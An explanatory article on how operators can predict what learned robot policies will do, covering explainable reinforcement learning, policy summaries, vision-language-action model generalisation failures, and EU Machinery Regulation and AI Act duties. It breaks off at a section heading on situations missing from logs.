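# Communicating the future behaviour of learned robot policies to human operators

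## Explaining a past decision and predicting future behaviour

A learned robot policy is a rule for choosing a robot's actions that is produced by training, on recorded examples or by trial and error, rather than written by an engineer. The robot's operators are the people who deploy it, supervise it, work beside it or can take over from it. They need to know what the robot will do, including in situations nobody has seen it handle. Research on this problem belongs partly to explainable artificial intelligence, the study of how to make AI systems understandable to people, and partly to human-robot interaction. Many of its methods date from 2017 to 2024.

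The behaviour of a conventional industrial robot is usually easy to explain and predict, because an engineer can open the program and find the line that stops the arm. A trained policy is usually a neural network, a very large set of numbers that together turn sensor readings into movements, and nobody can find the stopping condition by reading them. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot arm that helps a person assemble a chair. Older arms recorded the person's movement and replayed it almost unchanged. A learning arm gets demonstrations of how to insert one leg and has to extend them to the others, so its teacher cannot be sure whether it has learned the job or will break chair legs once it works alone. The researchers note that watching the arm run reveals only parts of what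 it has learned.

More people may soon be in that teacher's position. The logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

### States, actions and policies

A hypothetical robot arm lifts metal parts from a tray and places them in a drilling machine. Its state is the information the policy receives about the arm and its surroundings at one moment: the joint angles, whether the gripper holds a part, and the latest camera image. An action is something the arm can do at that moment, such as closing the gripper or slowing down. The policy, often written π, assigns an action a to every state s, so that π(s) = a. Some policies instead assign a probability to each action. *Teaching Robot Policies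 to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum whose policy may include reversing at stairs and cleaning around heavy objects.

In reinforcement learning the policy comes from trial and error. The designers fix a reward, a number that scores each step, say +1 for a part correctly seated and −10 for a collision, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy so that the total reward rises. Many of these algorithms also learn Q-values. A Q-value is the policy's own estimate of the total future reward if the robot takes a given action in a given state and follows the policy from then on:

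Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step and r₁ for the next, E is an average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the arm is holding a part above the machine, and Q is 0.9 for lowering the part and −4 for letting go, the choice of action matters a good deal in that state.

A Q-value reduces a whole future to one number, so an operator can't tell from a value of 0.9 whether the arm will pass left or right of somebody's hand. Topin and Veloso (2019) make this criticism in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. Training produces a policy and its value estimates, but not the outcomes of actions or the sequence of actions to come, and without those an operator has to trust the estimates blindly. To see a sequence, someone can run the policy from a starting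 state on the real robot, in a simulator or inside a model that predicts the result. Such a run is called a rollout.

Imitation learning trains a policy on human demonstrations instead of a reward. A person demonstrates the task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm by hand, and the algorithm trains the policy to pick the action that the person picked in each recorded state. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), large policies that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, are also usually trained on demonstrations. The wording of the instruction is part of a VLA's state. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) describes a hypothetical household robot that freezes when its owner asks it to clear the table "so I can work here", but succeeds when the owner asks it to pick up the white mug and put it in the bin.

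### "Why did you?" and "what will you do when?"

Someone who asks a robot "why did you do that?" wants an explanation of one action in one state. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021) describes a person who sends a robot for a cold fizzy drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. A good answer in this case is that the person's younger brother drank the cold one that morning.

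An operator deciding whether to deploy the robot, stand close to it or take over asks "what will you do when…?" about a great many states, most of which have not happened. Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah built an early method, from 2017, around three questions of roughly this kind. The brother's drink explains why the robot went to the pantry, but it doesn't help an operator predict whether the robot will climb the stairs with a full glass.

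Researchers have long sorted explanations in a similar way. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) divides more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of events or a single action. Others distinguish global explanations, which describe the whole policy, from local ones, which concern a single choice. Local explanations can also be about the future, since a robot can explain an action it is about to take, and some explanations of a single choice list the consequences the robot expects. But many local methods come from work on systems such as image classifiers, which make only one decision, and they still reflect that origin. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of the features behind an action leaves out how the action serves the longer goal and how the agent expects to handle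 what follows. Topin and Veloso therefore consider such an explanation insufficient for a supervisor who must decide whether to trust the system. Local explanations also belong to specific states, so somebody still has to choose the states, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes in passing.

Members of the public seem to care about the future too. For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 people videos and written reports of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions that they would ask the robot. The participants also rated the importance of getting an answer from 1 to 5. Questions about potential issues, such as what happens if the robot drops a piece of clothing, had the highest average rating of twelve categories (4.01). Why-questions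 had the second lowest (3.58), although people asked them more often than questions about potential issues (9.8% of questions against 6.1%). The participants were online volunteers who had no robot to supervise, and only four had ever programmed one. The 24 participants with more experience of robots devoted a larger share of their questions to potential issues, which hints that working operators would focus on them even more.

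The EU's Machinery Regulation (available on EUR-Lex) treats forecasts for operators separately from records of past decisions. It covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt these machines to communicate planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". A separate clause requires that the control system allow data on safety-related decisions to be recorded, and that the data be kept for a year, solely to show a national authority on request that the machine conforms. Under the general principles of the same annex, if the state of the art puts some objectives out of reach, the design must approach them as far as possible. *New Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (Heuer-James and Schmeling, 2023) gives January 2027 as the date from which the regulation applies.

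### Two policies that share a log

Suppose a floor sensor in the drilling cell switches on a warning lamp whenever a person steps inside. Engineers train two policies on the same recordings. Policy A slows the arm when the camera image contains a person, while Policy B slows it when the lamp is lit. The sensor never failed in the month on record.

| Person in the cell | Lamp | In the log | Policy A | Policy B |
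| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Off | Yes | Full speed | Full speed |
| Yes | On | Yes | Slow | Slow |
| Yes | Off | No | Slow | Full speed |
| No | On | No | Full speed | Slow |

A supervisor asks why the arm slowed down at 10:42. "A person had entered the cell" is a correct answer for Policy A. It is also correct for Policy B, because the person's entry lit the lamp that Policy B responds to. The contrastive explanation, that the arm would have kept its speed if nobody had entered, is correct for both policies too. Both explanations would still hold after another month of recordings with a working sensor. But if the sensor fails and somebody enters, the arm will keep moving at full speed under Policy B.

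A more careful method could inspect the network to find out whether the person or the lamp caused the action, which would settle the question in the toy case. In practice, somebody has to think of the lamp as a possible cause first, and even a known internal difference can be hard to turn into a forecast.

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, ran a larger version of the two-policy example. They trained 100 neural networks to control a simulated taxi that has to collect and deliver passengers without running out of fuel. The networks learned by imitation from identical data, and only the random numbers at the start of training varied. The researchers then used a model checker, a program that works through every situation a policy can reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically over five jobs and always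 finished them. However, these networks differed in how their inputs, such as fuel and position, ranked in importance. The researchers tested five of these policies on more jobs. With seven jobs, their chances of finishing were 0%, 100%, 0%, 17.6% and 94%. With eight, the highest chance was 23%, while the optimal policy that had supplied the training data still finished every time with ten.

Anyone who had read the five rankings would have known that the policies differed. Gross and colleagues leave the question of which ranking goes with which failure to future work. They conclude that explanations in such cases are "underdetermined", because several equally valid ones exist for the same behaviour. The taxi world is tiny, and the extra jobs are an artificial kind of novelty.

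Large policies for real robots have the same problem. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied two VLAs, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, fine-tuned on demonstrations in which each instruction goes with a narrow range of movements. A model can fit such data equally well by finding the object that the instruction refers to and acting on it, or by using the instruction to look up a familiar movement. Success in the demonstrated scenes does not show which method the model has learned. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects or changed the goal, so that success required a different action, both models' success rates fell at least 42 percentage points below their rates on familiar tasks.

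How they failed matters more to an operator than how often. When asked to put a plate on the cabinet, π0.5 could cleanly grasp the bowl from its training and put that there instead. In 381 targeted trials of π0.5, 69% of the rollouts followed a familiar behaviour and only 4% became incoherent, so a watching operator would mostly have seen smooth, competent motion towards the wrong goal. The arm also kept tracking objects by sight. It followed the target when the researchers moved it ten centimetres, and in all nine trials where they both swapped and shifted the objects, it accurately followed the wrong one. Chen and colleagues propose adding demonstrations in which the same instruction calls for different actions in different scenes, in effect filling in the missing rows of the table above. On a physical arm, this raised success at unseen positions from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40.

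Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, found over more than 420,000 rollouts that four of the five VLAs they examined gave the instruction less weight than the image whenever the scene alone made the goal clear. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction selected the movement, whereas in these scenes the image largely did. The two findings can both be true, since the conditions differ. An operator who has only seen the robot obey therefore cannot assume that it acted because of the instruction.

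### What an explanation of the past is good for

Explanations of past decisions are still useful, most plainly for fault diagnosis. After a collision, an engineer needs to know whether the camera missed the person or the policy received a good image and kept the arm moving, because the repairs are different. Sakai and Nagai accept that showing the basis of a system's judgement helps experts debug it, but they doubt that it means much to anyone else.

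An explanation of a past decision is also evidence about the policy. If investigators establish that the lamp caused the slow-down at 10:42, they can rule out Policy A and test the sensor. But the evidence has to be sound. Saliency maps are heat maps over the camera image that mark the regions that influenced an action, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) questioned whether they give useful explanations of how a learned agent behaves. People had been using such maps to explain agents' behaviour without the kind of checks that researchers had already run for image classifiers.

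Explanations of past decisions can also improve prediction. Among the earlier studies, the best evidence for this is an experiment in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019), which used an agent that plays the strategy video game StarCraft II. The 120 participants, in four groups, watched five short clips of play. Three of the groups could ask why the agent had or had not taken an action. The first got answers from a causal model, in which an action affects one quantity, which affects another, and so on to the reward. The second got more detailed versions of these answers, and the third got only the relevant variable. The fourth group got no explanations. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, scoring two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

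The group without explanations averaged 8.53 out of 16, only slightly above the 8 that a participant would have scored by answering "I don't know" every time. The group with the simpler causal answers averaged 10.90. If none of those points came from "I don't know" answers, the averages correspond to a little over four and about five and a half correct answers out of eight, a real but modest gain. Naming the relevant variable barely helped, with an average of 8.97.

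The causal answers helped because the mechanism participants had learned about was still at work in the test clips. Half of these clips involved a causal chain that participants had already met, with different values. The other half required them to combine chains from different clips, and they did slightly worse on these. The agent's designers had also supplied the structure of the causal model by hand. In the drilling cell, likewise, "it slows when a person enters" predicts well for as long as the lamp works.

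### Three horizons

"What will the robot do?" can refer to the next few seconds, the outcome of the current task, or behaviour across situations, and operators use each answer to make different decisions.

Someone with a hand near the arm or on the controls needs to know what the robot will do in the next few seconds. Many current policies predict a chunk of H future actions at once; the robot carries out the first B of them and then queries the policy again. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), the operator inspects this predicted motion and, if they expect an error, takes control before it occurs. The first B actions in the preview are more certain, because the next query may replace the last H − B. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes ways to display a preview, such as a transparent coloured copy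 of the robot that acts out the coming motion. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where a fall meant losing, previews let the team inspect each movement in a predefined sequence before the robot made it. For longer horizons, the same paper suggests a browsable list of all the coming actions, but a learned policy has no such list.

For the current task, an operator mostly wants to know whether the robot will succeed, so they can decide whether to walk away. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) used the internal activity of a VLA called OpenVLA to predict failure before the robot reached a state it could not recover from. Such a forecast can be right without indicating what the robot will do wrong.

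Before approving a deployment or painting a line on the floor for people to stand behind, a manager needs to know how the policy will behave across situations. That prediction has to cover a large number of possible states rather than start from the current one. Having good information at one horizon does not mean having it at the others. If a sensor died under Policy B, a preview would show the arm keeping its speed. This would help anyone watching at the time, but it would not have warned anyone the week before.

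### Summaries and how to judge them

Nobody can go through the states one by one, so most methods for the longest horizon begin with state abstraction. They group states that can be treated alike into a few abstract states that a person can grasp, such as "holding a part, person nearby". Topin and Veloso group states from which the policy goes on to behave similarly. One can then write a policy summary, a short account of how a policy behaves across situations, in rules, a graph, examples or text. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) uses the term more narrowly, to mean picking out pairs of states and actions that characterise the agent's overall behaviour.

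A summary shows more of a policy's behaviour than an explanation of one decision does, but it can still fail to distinguish two different policies. *I Don't Think So* (2021) warns that if two agents act alike in the states a method selects as important, their summaries may look similar even when their overall ability differs greatly.

Fidelity is how often a summary or forecast matches what the policy does. If σ(s) is the action that the summary gives for state s, fidelity over N test states is the fraction of them in which σ(s) = π(s). Fidelity depends heavily on which states are tested. The rule "slow if a person is in the cell, otherwise full speed" has a fidelity of 100% for both invented policies over the logged month. Its fidelity on an equal mix of the table's four rows is still 100% for Policy A but only 50% for Policy B.

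A faithful summary can still mislead a reader who misunderstands it, so researchers also use prediction tests, in which a person says what the robot will do in a situation they have not been shown. The goal is appropriate trust, which means relying on the robot where it will act correctly and intervening where it will not. An operator with appropriate trust in Policy B would work beside the arm while the lamp responds and stop the arm when the lamp stays dark.

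Questionnaires often measure people's trust in an agent, which is different from their ability to predict what it will do. In the StarCraft experiment, the causal answers improved prediction but did not significantly change how confident, predictable, reliable or safe people found the agent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* suggests that trust may need longer interaction, or that the agent was not a trustworthy player. If the agent was untrustworthy, the trust scores should not have risen.

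## Deciding what the operator must be able to predict

No operator can learn everything a policy would do, or needs to. What they must be able to predict depends on the decisions they make, so it is better to start from the operator's job than from the policy. For example, a worker whose only control is a stop button does not need to know which shelves the robot will visit this afternoon, and the planner who schedules those visits can do so without a preview of the gripper's next half-second.

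### From a job to a list of questions

Most jobs around robots involve four decisions: whether to deploy the robot, whether to give it a particular task, whether to enter its workspace and whether to take control. For each decision, someone writes down the situations where it arises, the robot behaviour that would change it, the time available to decide and the consequences of a wrong prediction.

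Ordinary situations can come from the robot's logs. Other situations have to come from people who know the site, accident reports and the manufacturer's risk assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), requires that assessment to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It also helps to vary the difficulty of the situations deliberately. To test a collision-avoidance system for ships with 34 navigators, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues built sixteen traffic situations at two levels of complexity.

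The behaviour the operator predicts must be something a person could check by watching, such as whether the robot will stop before the white line. A prediction that the robot "will be safe" cannot be marked right or wrong. The time available also limits how the behaviour can be explained, since an operator with three seconds cannot read a page of rules.

An operator can overestimate or underestimate the robot, and the two errors are rarely equally serious. Suppose fetching a crate by hand takes c minutes, and each crate the robot drops loses the operator L minutes. If p is the chance of a drop, sending the robot loses pL minutes on average, so it is worth sending only when p is below c/L. With invented values of 6 minutes for c and 60 for L, the limit is 10%. Knowing only that the robot "usually manages" doesn't help the operator decide, because drop rates of 5% and 15% both fit that description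 but call for opposite decisions.

Safety should not depend on the operator's prediction when a wrong guess could kill someone and there is only half a second to make it, however well the policy's behaviour is communicated. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers first to eliminate hazards or minimise risks by design, then to add protective measures, and only then to inform users of the risks that remain. A guard or an automatic stop can remove the need to predict what the policy will do, but people then need to know when that protection works.

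### Five questions about a warehouse robot

One invented example is a robot that drives between shelves, lifts out crates with an arm and carries them to packing stations. Its engineers trained the policy in another warehouse and have not changed it since. A separate laser scanner near the floor runs a conventional program that cuts the power when anything comes too close in front of the robot. Human pickers work in the same aisles. A supervisor at a desk oversees twelve of these robots and can drive any of them remotely.

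A picker might first ask, "Is it safe to walk past?" When the robot is driving towards the picker, the answer depends largely on the scanner, which the site can test. When the robot is standing still with its arm inside a shelf, the picker needs to know whether the arm will swing out during the next few seconds. The scanner doesn't help here, because it looks forward at ankle height and does not detect a person walking behind the robot, under the path of the arm. Wrongly expecting the arm to stay put could lead to a head injury, whereas an unnecessary detour takes half a minute, so the picker should wait unless there is a very reliable sign that the arm will not move.

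The same treatment of the other decisions gives a list like this one:

| Decision | Written question | Time to answer | Cost of a wrong guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy (site manager) | In aisles narrower than those it trained in, will the robot wait for an oncoming person, back out or try to squeeze past? | Weeks | An injury, or a useful robot left in storage |
| Assign a task (supervisor) | Will it deliver a crate wrapped in shiny film, or drop it? | One minute | An hour of clearing up, or six minutes of needless work |
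| Enter the workspace (picker) | If I walk behind it while its arm is in a shelf, will the arm come out before I have passed? | Three seconds | A head injury, or a short detour |
| Take control (supervisor) | It has stopped at a blocked aisle. Will it find another route within a minute, and which way will it move first? | Ten seconds | A traffic jam, or attention taken from eleven other robots |
| Deploy an update (site manager) | In which of these situations will the new version act differently? | Days | Staff rely on habits that no longer fit the robot |

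The list is short because it includes only questions whose answers someone would act on. It will be wrong at first, and a near miss that none of the five questions covers is a reason to add a sixth.

### What the robot is doing, why, and what happens next

An older and better-known scheme, the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, starts from what an autonomous system should show its operator. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory introduced it in 2014. They based it on situation awareness, a term from research on pilots for a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is about to happen. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) defines the model's Level 1 as the agent's current actions and plans, Level 2 as its reasoning, and Level 3 as its projection of future outcomes.

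For the warehouse robot, a Level 1 display might read "taking crate 81 to station 4 via aisle 7". Level 2 would add that aisle 6 is blocked. Level 3 would add an arrival time and the chance of a delay at the crossing.

Mercado and colleagues tested the levels in 2016, in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Each participant played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For every mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency: the plans alone, the plans with the agent's reasoning, and both of these with projected outcomes. The agent's advice was wrong in three of every eight missions because it had not taken account of outside information such as the commander's intent, so a participant who always accepted the advice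 would have been right in five of every eight.

Participants performed better as the agent became more transparent, and they also trusted it more and rated it as more usable. Neither self-reported nor objectively measured workload rose, and response times did not lengthen, although earlier research had found that greater transparency required more effort and time from operators. The 2017 paper reports better performance with more transparent agents across its authors' simulation experiments.

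These results support showing reasons and projections to someone who approves plans one at a time, but they don't transfer easily to learned policies. The levels were cumulative, so the third also contained the most information, and the experiment cannot separate the value of projections from the value of knowing more. Participants judged whether a plan was good and did not have to forecast what the agent would do. The agent also had explicit plans and reasons to display, whereas a neural network that turns images into arm movements does not store its reasons as sentences. Another method has to produce the reasons, and they can be wrong. Extra reasoning can also do harm. In a different simulation, operators performed worse and decided faster when the added information made the agent's reasons ambiguous, which looked like complacency.

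The levels also describe the mission in progress, so they would help the supervisor with the blocked aisle, and the picker if the display were on the robot. The site manager could not use even Level 3 detail about today's deliveries to answer the question about narrow aisles, because it concerns missions that have not begun.

### The duty to communicate planned actions

The EU requirement to tell operators what a self-evolving machine will do and why closely resembles Levels 1 and 2. It appears in the Machinery Regulation as point (g) of the ergonomic principles in Annex III, section 1.1.6. Where relevant, point (g) also requires manufacturers to make these machines respond adequately to people in general, for instance through words or gestures.

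Point (g) belongs to section 1.1.6, whose principles manufacturers must take into account to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress. Like most of the annex's requirements, it applies only where the corresponding hazard exists. It is therefore binding, but it falls well short of a general right to know how a robot will behave.

The definition of an operator also matters. The regulation includes people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so the supervisor at the desk qualifies. A picker who only shares the aisle is probably an "exposed person", meaning someone in a danger zone. The robot must respond adequately to exposed people but doesn't have to tell them what it plans to do. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, defends the distinction because people in different roles need different depths of information, but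 adds that some settings may need further roles, such as patients or family members. The distinction works badly in the warehouse, because the picker is the person under the robot's arm.

Under point (e) of the same list, designers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which limits how a manufacturer can sensibly satisfy point (g). Twelve live previews that the supervisor must watch for eight hours in case one goes wrong would communicate planned actions, but would also create the strain that point (e) is meant to prevent. A display that alerts the supervisor only when a robot meets a blocked aisle fits both points better, provided it reliably detects when attention is needed. The 2016 experiment offers little evidence on this, because its participants had a decision to make in every mission and never had to monitor for hours while nothing happened.

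"Planned actions" covers the next movement and perhaps the current task. Other parts of the annex are more useful to the site manager. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Where applicable, users must be able to test the safety functions, so the warehouse should be able to check its scanner. Mahler doubts that the limit on task and space will be easy to apply, because customers often set a robot's tasks and working area themselves and change them frequently.

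The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A corrigendum of July 2023 moved the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Machines placed on the market before then under the old directive can stay on sale. Industry groups asked for a delay to the provisions on protecting machines against tampering, but the Commission foresaw none, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). The July 2026 amendment to the regulation did not change point (g).

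Official guidance on how to comply is incomplete and will not be legally binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, by 11 November 2026 the Commission had released four chapters of its guide, on tampering and control systems, seating, vibrations and overhead power lines. The guide's editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions.

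### Whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving"

Point (g) applies only to machines with self-evolving behaviour, a term the regulation never defines. The warehouse robot's policy came from machine learning but has not changed since training. The same is true of many robot policies, so point (g) covers those robots only if a learned but fixed policy counts as self-evolving.

Several passages suggest that they don't. The risk assessment must include hazards that arise during a machine's life as an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, a phrase that fits poorly with a policy that never changes. The rules on control systems refer to a machine's learning phase and to settings or rules that the machine generates. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes machinery that can learn to perform new actions. Mahler largely equates the term with self-learning, and gives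 the example of a robot that gets better at avoiding obstacles by encountering them.

The case for including frozen policies rests more on the purpose of the rules. Another recital, which Mahler quotes, justifies stricter treatment by the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of these systems, and freezing a neural network doesn't make it less opaque. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the rules cover capabilities that came from learning, whenever the learning took place, and expressly includes reinforcement learning policies frozen after training. Intertek sells conformity services and would gain from a broad reading, though that doesn't make its argument wrong.

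The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", as quoted in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The word "may" makes adaptation optional, so a frozen model can qualify. The Machinery Regulation has no such "may", but this is weak evidence that its wording excludes frozen models, because legislators adopted it a year before the AI Act. Commission staff seem to have treated the two laws as matching. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024) says that, for machinery, high-risk AI "translates into" safety systems with self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning. If the match is exact, the Machinery Regulation's wording includes frozen safety models. However, the document was an unadopted draft and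 explicitly not an official position.

The narrower reading fits the words better, but it would exempt most of the policies whose behaviour operators find hardest to predict, which is difficult to reconcile with the reasons the legislators gave. Until a court decides, a cautious manufacturer will assume that point (g) applies. Planned updates are another reason for caution, because a policy retrained every month on warehouse data is frozen only between updates, and the risk assessment should cover software changes the manufacturer already foresees.

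### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems come closer to covering the site manager's questions. Article 13 requires instructions that describe a system's capabilities and limitations, including foreseeable circumstances that may lead to risks. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can understand those limitations, override the system and stop it.

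For robots that count as machinery, these duties no longer apply directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's product list (Annex I), where only a few of the Act's articles apply, not including Articles 13 and 14. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until then, point (g) and the points around it are the main EU product rules on what a learning machine must communicate to its operator.

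Other robots remain under the AI Act itself. Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 August 2028 to surgical robots whose AI is high-risk under the rules for medical devices. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists separately, whatever hardware the software runs on. Mahler gives the example of a robot running software for migration control.

The new machinery requirements may also not cover the policy that operators most want to predict. They will apply only to AI that the Act classes as high-risk, which for machinery depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) requires one for machine-learning systems only if they are self-evolving and ensure safety functions. If the warehouse replaced its laser scanner with a learned person detector, the detector could well qualify, assuming that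 frozen models count as self-evolving. The policy that moves the arm probably would not, because its job is to fetch crates.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and workers can die when it fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the change should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act. The amendment requires a level of protection consistent with the Act's, so whether workers lose anything besides time will depend on how the Commission writes the new requirements.

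### Matching questions to methods

Once the questions are written down, the choice of method depends heavily on access to logs, a simulator, Q-values or the policy's weights. Logs of past states and actions are the easiest to get, but they contain only what has already happened, and in the drilling cell they never included a failed sensor. A simulator can produce the missing situations, as far as it resembles the site. Q-values exist only if training produced them, and training a policy to imitate demonstrations usually doesn't. The weights, the numbers that make up the neural network, are often the supplier's trade secret. A warehouse that wants answers to its five questions would do well to settle access before it signs the contract.

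| Kind of question | Kind of method | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What does it do in situations of this type? | Rules about groups of states | Logs; a simulator for rare situations |
| What does it usually do after that? | Graph of abstract states | Logs of whole runs or a simulator; value estimates for some methods |
| Where does its choice of action matter most? | Selected examples of behaviour | Logs or a simulator, often with Q-values |
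| What would it do in a case I have not seen? | Teaching with demonstrations and tests | A simulator or a large store of recordings |
| Can I have the main points in plain words? | Summary written by a language model | Logs, or a summary from another method |
| Where will it move in the next few seconds? | Preview of intended motion | The running policy's predicted actions |
| Will it finish this task? | Forecast of success or failure | Logs marked with outcomes; weights for methods that read internal activity |
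| What has changed since the update? | Comparison of versions and a new prediction test | Both versions, in a simulator or on the robot |

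## Describing the policy in rules about groups of situations

A log of past states and actions is enough to produce rules, so producing them requires little access to the robot. For example, the rule "I inspect when a part is in view" covers thousands of camera images in eight words, and an operator can apply it to a part that has not yet arrived. Whether the rule will hold for that part depends on where the rule came from.

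Several later methods build on *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017). The system it presents works from recordings of what a controller does, so it can describe both hand-written programs and trained neural networks. It builds sentences from predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about a state, such as "the belt is moving". A person writes the predicates in advance and attaches an English phrase to each.

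### From a log to a sentence

Suppose a robot beside a conveyor belt either inspects a part or waits (this example is invented). A programmer first marks which variables to record and which functions count as actions. *Towards A Robot Explanation System* (Han, Allspaw and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that takes a snapshot of those variables before and after each function call. The snapshots form a graph in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow to the state that followed. Other methods show operators such a graph to tell them what happens next, but here it is only the data from which the rules are built.

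The system then labels every recorded state with the predicates that are true of it. With two predicates, the log might look like this:

| Part in view | Belt moving | Visits | Most frequent action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 40 | Inspect |
| Yes | No | 12 | Inspect |
| No | Yes | 31 | Wait |
| No | No | 9 | Wait |

To describe when the robot inspects, the system collects the states in which inspecting dominates the other actions. These are the target states, and all the others are non-targets. Writing V for "a part is in view" and M for "the belt is moving", the two target rows give the formula

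(V ∧ M) ∨ (V ∧ ¬M)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The formula is correct but clumsy. The Quine–McCluskey method, a procedure from the 1950s for shortening logical formulas, merges any two terms that differ in exactly one place:

(V ∧ M) ∨ (V ∧ ¬M) = V ∧ (M ∨ ¬M) = V

The belt is either moving or not, so M drops out. With more predicates, the method keeps merging terms until no two can be combined, then picks the smallest set of merged terms that covers every target. The sentence template "I … when …" then turns V into "I inspect when a part is in view."

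The method loses some information even when it works correctly. If the robot inspected on only 60% of its visits to the target states and waited on the rest, inspecting would still be the most frequent action, so the sentence would be the same. An operator who relied on it would be wrong about 40% of those visits.

### Three questions and three searches

The system answers three forms of question, and each requires a different search of the log.

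| Question | What the system compares | Invented answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When do you inspect? | States where inspecting dominates, against all the others | I inspect when a part is in view. |
| Why didn't you inspect? | The state in question, against states where the robot does inspect | I didn't inspect because no part was in view. |
| What will you do when the belt is moving? | The actions that dominate in all logged states fitting the description | I inspect if a part is in view, and otherwise I wait. |

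The "why didn't you" search finds a difference between cases, which may not be the cause. In the table of visits, only the missing part distinguishes a stopped belt with no part in view from both inspecting rows. But if the log had no row for a part on a stopped belt, "because the belt was not moving" would separate the cases equally well. The system could then give that as the reason, even though the belt does not influence this robot.

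Of the three questions, only "What will you do when…?" is about the future, but its answer depends the most on past data. The search looks for logged states that fit the description and returns nothing if there are none. The rule that answers "When do you…?" does extend to situations the robot has never met, but this is a result of the minimisation, not of evidence about what the policy would do there.

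### The three case studies

Hayes and Shah tried the system on three controllers. The number of possible predicate combinations, which doubles with each added predicate, measures the range of situations each description had to cover.

| Case | Controller | Predicates | Possible combinations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveries on a 4×4 grid | Reinforcement learning with a table of values | 9 | 512 |
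| CartPole | Neural network | 10 | 1,024 |
| Inspection of parts on a conveyor | Hand-written conditions | 6 | 64 |

The delivery description came from 250 observed actions. CartPole is a standard exercise in which a simulated cart moves left or right to balance a pole on top of it.

The evaluation compared the generated descriptions with experts' descriptions. It did not test whether people could use either kind to predict the robot's behaviour, although Hayes and Shah present the system as a way to help non-experts diagnose faults. Agreement with an expert is stronger evidence for the hand-written inspection program, whose conditions an expert can read, than for the CartPole network, which nobody can read in the same way. An expert who describes that network may just be describing how a sensible controller would balance a pole.

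The inspection case is therefore the most informative. The expert's rule includes the condition "part detected", while the generated rule omits it. The omission is harmless if another condition in the rule can only be true once the robot has detected a part. But the minimiser would also drop the condition if a part happened to be present whenever the other conditions held in the logged runs. An operator who reads only the generated rule cannot tell which of these happened.

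### Situations missing from the log

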